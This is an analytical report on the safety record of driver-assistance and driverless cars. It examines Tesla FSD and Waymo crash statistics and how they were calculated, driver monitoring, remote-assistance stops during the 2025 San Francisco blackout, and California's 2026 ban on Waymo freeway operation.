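Tesla seems to have gone further. It says FSD requires a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel, but many customers report that they can take their hands off for long periods, according to Claims Journal. In December 2025 Musk said on X that FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. He has argued that strict alerts can backfire because some drivers switch the system off to use their phones. That may well happen, but it would justify looser monitoring only if those drivers caused more harm than the extra texting with FSD on.

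The difference between official terms and public messages makes monitoring harder. Two-thirds of the transport specialists in the survey that Reuters reported in July 2026 thought advertising overstated what driver-assistance systems can do. Drivers have less reason to heed an alert to watch the road if the company's chief executive has said that texting is sometimes fine.

### Can monitoring make Level 2 last?

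Supporters of Level 2 can argue that the failures so far come from poor monitoring and that better designs already exist. Suppose a driver catches 99% of system failures when attentive and 70% when distracted, and is distracted a third of the time, as the most frequent users in the Volvo study were. If the system fails once every 1,000 miles, the driver would miss a failure about every 9,400 miles. Halving the time spent distracted would increase that to about 17,000 miles, and eliminating distraction would increase it to 100,000. The 70% is a guess, but the calculation shows why monitoring is worth improving even if it never works perfectly.

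Critics reply that people are bad at watching automation and that cameras can't change this. The NTSB accepts much of this argument, citing decades of research on how poorly people monitor machines. It considers systems that keep the driver involved by design a stronger remedy than warnings. Drivers who trust the car too much can also miss a sudden hazard while looking at the road, as happened on the test track, and even perfect monitoring would not prevent that.

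Supervision has a built-in weakness, as critics say, but this doesn't make Level 2 unworkable. Monitoring could probably prevent much of the harm from distraction while doing little about misplaced trust. To reduce the harm from misplaced trust, carmakers would have to improve how the software handles sudden hazards, starting with stopped cars at motorway speeds, or keep drivers physically involved through shared steering.

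Much of what buyers pay for in driver assistance is a more relaxing drive, and both remedies for inattention, stricter alerts and shared steering, make the drive less relaxing. A carmaker may therefore win customers from its competitors by warning drivers less. A common minimum standard would remove that advantage, but the United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring, and NHTSA is still researching how to test monitoring systems.

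## What the crash records show for assisted and driverless cars

Police reports and insurance claims come closer than studies of distraction to showing whether people crash more or less often when a car helps them drive. For both assisted and driverless cars, researchers calculate crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of ordinary driving. They disagree mostly about which ordinary driving to use for the comparison.

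### Nissans and BMWs with partial automation

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, has claims data from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. In 2021 it compared cars of the same models that had different safety equipment. IIHS (2024) summarises the results for property damage liability claims, which pay for damage the insured driver does to other people's vehicles.

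On Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, these claims were 8% lower with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought a further reduction. On BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, claims were 13% lower with warning and braking, and 25% lower when the cars also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's Level 2 system, Driving Assistant Plus, brought no statistically significant further reduction. The cruise control may not be the reason for the larger reduction, because the cars that had it also had a better automatic brake, which used a camera as well as radar.

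Insurance claims don't record the type of road or whether the system was on, and many come from car-park bumps that no motorway assistant could prevent. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, therefore studied the same vehicles in police reports from 17 states. She counted only crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane, and looked at motorway-type roads separately from slow ones.

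On motorways, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often than Rogues without them. ProPILOT Assist also seemed to help, as the table shows.

| Crash type and conditions | Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, compared with Rogues that had only crash-avoidance features | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, motorways | 26% lower | 45% lower to no difference |
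| Rear-end, limits of 35 mph or less | 43% lower | 20% to 59% lower |
| Lane departure, motorways | 25% lower | 44% lower to no difference |
| Lane departure, limits of 35 mph or less | 31% lower | 7% to 49% lower |
| Lane departure, motorways in the dark | 43% lower | 6% to 65% lower |

The results for slow local roads, in the second and fourth rows, give reason to doubt that ProPILOT Assist was preventing the crashes. Drivers seldom use it on these roads, and below 37 mph it can centre the car only when there is another vehicle to follow. If the system were preventing the crashes, the difference should have been smaller on these roads, but for both crash types it was at least as large.

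Cicchino suspected that headlights explained the difference. Rogues of those years had headlights that IIHS rated either poor or acceptable, and the ones with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the acceptable ones. That fits the large difference in the dark. But other IIHS research found that acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, well short of 43%, and they should matter less when the car ahead has its tail lights on. Buyers who paid for the full package may also have been more careful drivers in ways that age, sex and state of residence don't capture. The slow-road results show that these cars' crash rates differed by 30% or 40% for reasons largely unrelated to partial automation.

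BMWs with Driving Assistant Plus had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than BMWs with lane-departure prevention alone, but the estimate ranged from 32% fewer to 17% more, so it shows no clear benefit.

The studies offer "no convincing evidence" of a safety benefit from partial automation, as Cicchino puts it, but they could easily have missed a real effect. They therefore don't quite support the conclusion of IIHS's president, David Harkey, that partial automation is a convenience "like power windows or heated seats". In one trial that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers had Pilot Assist on for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, and Super Cruise was never used in 28% of Cadillacs and other General Motors cars that had it. If drivers used a system for a tenth of their miles, halving the crash risk while it was on would lower their crash rate by 5%, and doubling the risk would raise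 it by 10%. Neither change would stand out in data this noisy.

Motorway assistants can also prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintended lane-departure crashes on interstates. If drivers used a perfect system for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and automatic braking already prevents some of those.

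These were early systems in cars that are now seven to 13 years old. Cicchino cites a study of General Motors cars that found no meaningful difference in crash risk with Super Cruise, a newer design. Tesla's FSD is a different case because it also drives on city streets, where most crashes happen.

### Tesla's figures and their comparison group

Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between *major collisions*, which mostly means crashes that set off an airbag or another single-use restraint. The figure for FSD comes from The Next Web (2026) and the others from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

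| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD (Supervised) on | 5.3 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 855,000 |
| All US vehicles, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 |

FSD looks eight times as safe as the national average and 2.4 times as safe as Teslas driven with the system off. The second comparison is much fairer, because a driver deciding whether to switch FSD on already has a modern car with automatic braking.

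The national comparison has a more basic error. Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars, but for everyone else it counts crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When a University of Michigan statistician redid an earlier version of the calculation for Reuters, using airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold, according to the Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). Teslas are also newer, averaging 4.1 years old compared with 12.8 for American vehicles overall.

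Tesla defends its choice of the federal tow-away data as the closest match to its own definition of a major collision. It acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower the national figure, but considers FSD's advantage "clear and undeniable", especially in the comparison within its own fleet.

Tesla compares FSD with manual driving in most detail in *Article 39*, a set of studies it prepared for European regulators. FSD covered nearly two billion miles in 2025. Its rate of major collisions was 69% lower than that of manually driven Teslas with active safety features on main urban roads, 50% lower on the streets that feed them, and 40% lower on local streets. Splitting the results by type of road removes one obvious bias, because FSD can no longer look safer merely because it is used on motorways.

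Tesla admits that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Suppose that on one type of road, hard miles are three times as dangerous as easy ones. Suppose also that owners' manual miles are half easy and half hard, while nine-tenths of their FSD miles are easy. FSD's crash rate would then be 40% lower even if the system made no difference. This could explain the whole result for local streets but not the 69% reduction, because even if every FSD mile were easy, the rate would be only 50% lower. For the choice of miles alone to produce a 69% reduction, hard miles would have to be far more than three times as dangerous as easy ones.

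The engineer Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, lists more than a dozen problems with Tesla's public figures. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual, which lowers the FSD total and raises the manual one. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them. This seriously weakens any comparison with federal data, but it matters less within Tesla's fleet, because manually driven Teslas have the same equipment. Koopman concludes that FSD might be safer or more dangerous than manual driving, and that Tesla's report isn't enough to determine which.

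A rough outside check suggests that the five-second rule has not kept most crashes out of Tesla's count. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog very critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments in federal reports on Tesla's driver-assistance systems from January to September 2026. Early in the year, drivers were covering more than 20 million FSD miles a day. At that pace, they would cover about 5.5 billion miles in nine months. That works out to one airbag crash every 5.7 million miles, close to Tesla's own figure. However, the mileage comes from Tesla, and the crashes may include some with the older Autopilot.

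Motorhead's main point is that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. Some of that rise would happen even if the software hadn't changed, because the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in a year. If those miles are three times as risky as highway miles, as Tesla's national baseline implies, the shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%.

EVwire (2026) reports that Tesla counted no collisions in 26 million highway miles driven with FSD in Europe, where most customers have had the system for only a few months. Manually driven Teslas had 88 collisions in 267 million miles, a rate equivalent to between eight and nine in 26 million. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. More likely explanations are that new users choose good days and easy motorways to try the system, and that FSD reduces collisions.

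Outsiders can't separate these explanations because Tesla doesn't release the underlying data. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, complain that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about such cases. Tesla's figures suggest that a large increase in severe crashes is unlikely, but they are too weak to show how large the benefit is or that the software caused it.

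### How IIHS made Waymo's crashes comparable

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers is also difficult because companies and people report different kinds of crashes. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. People generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and often don't report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

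Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' reports one at a time. They took 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. About a quarter of those had happened off public roads or under manual control, or were not really crashes, and two had no usable description. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had been one without expensive sensors or a company's name on its side. They always counted a crash that set off an airbag, but usually did not count one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

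Only 159 of the 736 qualified as police-reportable crashes, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo's cars were driving without a human in 64 of them.

For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, and federal estimates of miles driven. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. That left about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles. A collision between two cars counts as two involvements, one for each driver.

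The main result is that Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% lower than the human rate. They had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The count of 64 crashes could have been higher or lower by chance. If crashes happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. For 64 crashes that is 8, so two standard deviations either way gives a range of 48 to 80 crashes, or about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, which is well under half the human rate even at the top.

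A larger worry is that the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. They were certain about only 25 of the 64 crashes and marked the other 39 "maybe". Counting just the 25 would put Waymo 88% below the human rate. The difference would disappear only if Waymo had about 203 police-reportable crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 driverless incidents they set aside. Three people read each report, so an error that large is hard to believe.

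Teoh and colleagues are not fully independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo's safety researchers, and the mileage data come from Waymo. But IIHS paid for the work, and the crash reports are public federal records.

### Four cities, two of them uncertain

| City | Driverless miles, millions | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
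|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

Austin's result is almost uninformative because it is based on only two crashes. The true crash rate there could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

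In San Francisco, Waymo's 25 crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from 4% to 58% below the human one, so on these figures alone its advantage could be tiny. But the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo was driving in the dense city, where people crash more often per mile. A comparison with human drivers in the city alone would probably favour Waymo more.

Pooling the cities could have distorted the total because Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where the human crash rate is highest. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles in that city gives 3.84 crashes per million miles instead of 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 67% lower than the human rate instead of 68%.

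Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, 91% less often than people did. The researchers thought the Waymo was clearly or possibly the main cause of only ten of the 64 crashes, and it was standing still before 28 of them. Crashes with cyclists were the one type that showed no sign of improvement, but there were only three.

### Waymo's own count to June 2026

Waymo publishes a similar comparison with more than five times the mileage. Its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026.

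| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag set off in the car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo had about three of the crashes counted in the last row, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin, up from half a million, and its rate of injury crashes there is 84% below the human rate.

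The method comes from peer-reviewed papers, most recently *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It counts only outcomes that are easy to identify, such as an injury or an airbag deployment, to avoid judging minor incidents. Waymo adjusts the human figures by assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human injury rate by nearly half. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

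Without the first adjustment, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would still be 74% lower. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons don't use that adjustment.

The adjustment for location makes a large difference in San Francisco. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes almost exactly matches the rate from IIHS's figures after the same allowance for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, the IIHS figure with that allowance is 1.87 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The injury crash rate of Waymo's cars there is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 64% below the IIHS figure. The city's busiest streets are surely more dangerous than the suburbs across the bay, so 64% is probably too low. But much of the 90% reduction depends on a model of where crashes happen.

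### Why deaths take so much longer to settle

Waymo says it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately. The US death rate has recently been a little over 1.1 per 100 million miles, so average driving would produce about three deaths over the distance Waymo had covered by June. A fleet would have to drive about that far, some 270 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than average.

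Any fleet that large will eventually be in a fatal crash, whoever causes it, and showing that it is safer than average drivers will then take far more miles. If its true death rate were half the average, the expected number of deaths over 1.1 billion miles would be six, compared with 12 for average drivers. A fleet no safer than average would have just under a 5% chance of six or fewer deaths over that distance, so 1.1 billion miles is about the minimum for concluding that the fleet is safer. A fleet that was only 20% safer would need more than six billion miles.

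These distances depend on the measure used. In the IIHS study, vehicles driven by people were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national one partly because two cars in the same fatal crash count twice. With that benchmark, a fleet needs about half as many miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. At the human rate, only 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and there would be none about a third of the time.

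Serious injuries are the best substitute for deaths for now, because they are common enough to count and usually come from the same kinds of crash. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they can only include crashes that people have already had.

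### Empty cars, easier roads, changing software

Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which lowers their rate of injury crashes because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied ones, Waymo's rate of such crashes would have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. The total number of crashes doesn't depend on whether anyone is inside, and neither do the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags go off even in an empty car.

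Nearly half of robotaxi miles in California have no rider. At 1.28 crashes per million miles driven, that comes to about 2.5 per million miles with a rider, which is still about 40% below the human rate for all driving. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* objects that the extra miles add to congestion, and that the crash count leaves out times when robotaxis block emergency vehicles or pass stopped school buses. These are fair criticisms of the service, but they don't undermine the crash rates.

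The same article calls the human average too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe", and note that it includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. The average is still the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. For a higher standard, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that it did with the insurer Swiss Re. Its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Because this comparison uses only recent human-driven cars, it avoids the objection about old cars, which still applies to Tesla's national comparison.

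Critics also say that Waymo drives on easier roads, and Quartz reports analysts' point that its cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. Both comparisons leave out human freeway driving too, so Waymo gains no advantage by avoiding freeways. Within cities, though, its cars seem to use slower streets. Nearly half of its crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow streets tend to make crashes milder, but they also have more junctions, cyclists and parked cars per mile. Waymo's weighting by location partly accounts for these differences. Neither study adjusts for time of day or covers snow, country roads or the freeways where Waymo suspended service in November after trouble in construction zones.

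The objection about changing software is harder to answer because Waymo's published rates combine every driverless mile since the service began, despite many software changes and the addition of new vehicles. Four-fifths of the miles in the IIHS study came from 2024, when the crash rate was 1.18 per million miles, down from 1.75 the year before. The fall is encouraging but could be chance, since 2023 had only 16 crashes.

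A cumulative average can also hide a recent rise in crashes. About 50 million of Waymo's 271 million miles date from the second quarter of 2026. If an update had doubled the rate of injury crashes for that whole quarter, the published figure would have gone from 82% below the human rate to 79% below. Waymo says that shorter periods contain too few crashes to analyse, and that it tests each version before release. At its current mileage the first argument is getting weaker, at least for injury crashes, because a quarter now contains about 34, enough to notice a doubling.

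### One company's record

None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues also found 41 police-reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars, but Cruise never published comparable mileage, so it is impossible to tell whether that number is high or low for the distance driven. Of Cruise's incidents, 35% were serious enough to count as police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. That could mean Cruise had worse crashes, or only that it had fewer trivial ones.

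Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues want monthly mileage from every operator, broken down by place and by whether a human was supervising. They also warn that reading every report by hand will soon be impossible as fleets grow. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) released in June, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to also require mileage and the data behind any public safety claim a company makes. NHTSA says it collects the reports to find defects early and did not design the system for comparing companies.

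### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's driverless cars have covered few miles, and their crash reports are hard to interpret. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) calculated in February that the cars crashed nearly nine times as often as human drivers, who it says crash once every 500,000 miles. That implies about one robotaxi crash every 57,000 miles.

The calculation's benchmark for human drivers, one crash per 500,000 miles, is close to the national figure for crashes. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. Correcting this mistake, which Waymo warns against, reduces the ratio from nearly nine to about five. Federal reports also include incidents that few people would report to the police. If only 22% of Tesla's reports were police-reportable, the share IIHS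 found across all companies, its robotaxis would have had one such crash every 260,000 miles, about the same as human drivers in the IIHS cities. The true share is probably higher, because by then the reporting rules excluded more minor crashes. Tesla's early robotaxis may therefore have been somewhat worse than human drivers, even though most still had a safety monitor on board.

More recent reports add incidents but little information about the crash rate. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four more in July, one of them a collision while a remote operator was involved. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight Cybercab crashes in the model's first two months of service. Tesla has not published the Cybercab's mileage, so it is unclear whether eight crashes is alarming, as it would be over 100,000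 miles, or unremarkable, as it would be over three million.

A count of crashes can reveal little about what happened in each one. *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, from The Machine Record, describes a robotaxi in Dallas that drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph in September. One of its two riders later reported seeking medical care. The federal database lists this as a crash with a minor injury and hospitalisation, though most drivers would call it a bump rather than a crash.

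### Why the two records can't be ranked

Waymo's driverless cars have a crash that sets off their own airbags about once every 20 million miles, and Teslas with FSD on have a major collision about once every 5.3 million. This difference alone is not enough to conclude that the driverless car is about four times as safe.

But more than half of FSD's miles are on highways, where crashes are rarer and impacts harder, while Waymo's figure covers only city streets, many of them slow. Tesla also counts crashes that set off some restraints other than airbags. Owners choose when to switch FSD on and may keep it off in the rain, whereas Waymo's cars have to take whatever trips riders book within the service area. Nobody has published the figures needed to correct for all these differences.

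Even on identical roads, the two rates would measure different things, because Waymo's covers the software alone and Tesla's covers the software plus a driver ready to intervene. FSD's rate of one major collision every 5.3 million miles doesn't show how many collisions drivers prevented. The software alone could have had one every 530,000 miles, with drivers preventing nine out of ten, or one every 53,000 miles, with drivers preventing 99 out of 100. The combined rate matters to an owner who intends to keep watching the road, but it is of little help to a company deciding whether the owner can stop watching.

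## How fast the limits of driverless service are widening

The number of cities served is only one of the limits on driverless service. An operational design domain can also widen to include more types of road, worse weather and more hours of the day, and the cars may come to need less human help within it. These limits can change at different rates, and one can tighten while another loosens. Waymo expanded from six metropolitan areas to 15 between February and October 2026, but in the same year it twice stopped carrying passengers on freeways.

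Waymo is already approved to operate at all hours in California, so its hours there can't widen further. California is the best place to track most of the other limits, because its Public Utilities Commission requires driverless passenger services to file data every quarter. In practice, the data cover only Waymo. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* explains that Tesla carries passengers in the state under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, which requires no such reports, and that Zoox's rides in San Francisco were still free in August. The filings also leave out Waymo's cars in other states, which make up a little under half of its fleet.

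### More territory, fewer rides

The table compares the second and third quarters of 2026, using the state data that Hubbard analysed. Most of the second-quarter totals are calculated from the percentage changes.

| Measure | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census tracts (small statistical areas) in the reported territory | 1,796 | 6,298 | 3.5 times as many |
| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million | 18% more |
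| Miles with a rider on board | 16.6 million | 17.3 million | About 4% more |
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million | 3% fewer |
| Share of miles without a rider | 41.1% | 47.9% | 6.8 points more |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 | None |

The California territory in the first row more than tripled in three months because the Commission approved Waymo's larger area in August. Driverless service did not necessarily grow as much. The public data don't show how many trips took place in each tract, so some of the new tracts may have had no rides.

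Rides fell because July and August were weak, while Waymo was still bringing its cars back to the freeways. September was its busiest month yet in California, with 1,528,823 rides, 50% more than in September 2025. But much of the past year's growth came in the last quarter of 2025. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows 3.9 million ride requests in that quarter, 40% more than in the quarter before. Waymo fulfilled 95.5% of them, or about 3.7 million rides, and its total for the third quarter of 2026 was only about 10% higher.

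Hubbard suggests that Waymo's cars may have driven so many empty miles because the company added cars faster than riders, sent cars out to prepare new territory, or spread them inefficiently while only some freeways were open. If preparation is the main reason, the empty share should fall once the new areas have customers. If Waymo has more cars than it can fill, the empty share and the cost of each ride will stay high.

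### Waymo's share of California's driving

The Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Functional System Travel* (2025) reports that vehicles in California covered 325,959 million miles in 2024, or about 81,490 million per quarter. Waymo's 33.3 million miles are 0.041% of that quarterly figure, or one mile in about 2,450. FHWA's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 29,479 million miles for June 2026. Three months at that rate would put Waymo's share at 0.038%. Counting only miles with a rider on board, the share is about 0.02%.

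Under the two-track forecast, driverless vehicles would account for up to a tenth of all miles worldwide. Waymo would have to multiply its share of miles in California by about 245, which takes eight doublings, to reach a tenth in that state alone. Its mileage there nearly doubled in the past year. Waymo would reach a tenth in late 2034 if its mileage doubled every year from now on, or in about 2040 if it grew by 50% a year, as September's rides did.

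Growth has already slowed in percentage terms. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) puts driverless passenger services in California at just over two million miles in the three months to May 2024. If the two counts are comparable, mileage then rose about sixteenfold in 28 months, doubling every seven months on average. The latest doubling took about a year. Growing businesses normally slow in this way, but the slowdown makes a date of 2034 look optimistic.

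### What counts as a remote-assistance stop

Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 206 miles. During these stops, Waymo's remote team advises the car but does not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A Waymo has already stopped when it requests help, so the risk to people comes mainly from where it has stopped and for how long. Such a stop is neither a crash nor a period of remote driving. The hypothetical Level 2 car in earlier examples needed help less often, once every 1,000 miles rather than once every 206, but its driver had only seconds to prevent a crash.

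The closest official category is the *stoppage event*, which the Commission defined in its 2024 decision. It occurs when a car stops, can't proceed without outside help, and stays there for a minimum time. Companies report fleet totals for events of 30 seconds or more, and details of each event of two minutes or more. Waiting at a red light doesn't count unless the car then needs help to leave. San Francisco had suggested reporting every call for remote help, while the companies wanted to report only the cars that staff had to retrieve in person.

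If the 30-second rule was used to count the 161,824 stops, the total leaves out shorter halts and any advice given to a moving car. It may also include stops where the car would have managed alone. Waymo has argued that only an expert review of each event can show for certain whether a car needed the help it received. Because of these uncertainties, the trend is more useful than the level. The trend was flat, so on this measure the cars did not become more independent in those six months, though the software may have improved while the driving got harder.

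The quarter's stops averaged about 73 an hour across the state. If each occupied a helper for two minutes, two or three people could handle the average load, but Waymo needs more because requests don't arrive evenly.

### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote helper to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The driving software could therefore mostly cope, but the helpers could not keep up with the requests for confirmation.

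Waymo (2026) told the Commission that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm and that it suspended service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the area affected by the blackout and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or nearly two per car. By comparison, the average Waymo in California made fewer than one remote-assistance stop a day in the third quarter of 2026. In more than 96% of the blackout stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Someone had to end the others by hand, which were fewer than 64.

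San Francisco's emergency services had a much worse afternoon than one would expect from the 96% figure. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the busiest period came after Waymo had suspended service.

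SFMTA concedes that it can't always separate the trouble the cars caused from the trouble the blackout caused. It also can't check where the longest stops were, because Waymo treats those details as confidential. Its main worry is a larger emergency, such as an earthquake, with more driverless cars on the streets. The flat rate of stops supports that worry, because if the cars keep requesting help as often per mile, doubling the fleet will double the number of requests during a blackout.

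Waymo has since added an alert for sudden spikes in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The dispatchers' calls in December lasted five minutes on average. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the blackout showed a need to regulate remote assistance itself.

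### A year on and off the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of freeway testing. In April and May 2026, some of its cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who "felt utterly helpless" during a ride in May, when, by their account, the car went through cones and swerved around trucks with police sirens behind it.

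Waymo pulled its cars off freeways within days. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A software update was meant to help the cars recognise such scenes and choose routes around them, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). The cars gradually returned to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles from the end of July.

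On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo on a San Francisco freeway tried to get around Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic in all lanes to protect something ahead. Neither incident caused a collision or an injury.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo must show it has taken "effective corrective actions" before the department will lift the order. Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in every market that had them, including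 Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply. It still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Both the order and the national suspension appeared to be in force in early December.

The DMV's order closed freeways to Waymo without changing the boundary on its permit map. Interstates and other freeways carry about 46% of all miles driven in California, according to FHWA figures. By that measure, the order removed more driving than Waymo could regain by adding many new suburbs. It also affects trips Waymo can still make, since a ride across Los Angeles on surface streets may take too long to be worth booking.

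It is hard to tell how much the summer's update helped. Public freeway service ran for about six months before the first suspension, then for a little over three months before the November incidents. The shorter second period does not rule out an improvement, because the cars may have passed many more closures during it and handled most of them correctly. The DMV's statement covers the incursions the agency knows about and does not include a rate.

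The three cars near Burlingame also illustrate a risk of shared software. When one person misreads a line of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so if one misreads a layout of cones, the next may well misread it too. A specific weakness is therefore more dangerous in a fleet than in one driver, though one good correction can fix every car.

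### Why the crash record gave no warning

Waymo's crash record is much better than that of human drivers, and the DMV's order doesn't contradict it. The record could not show this problem, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crashes.

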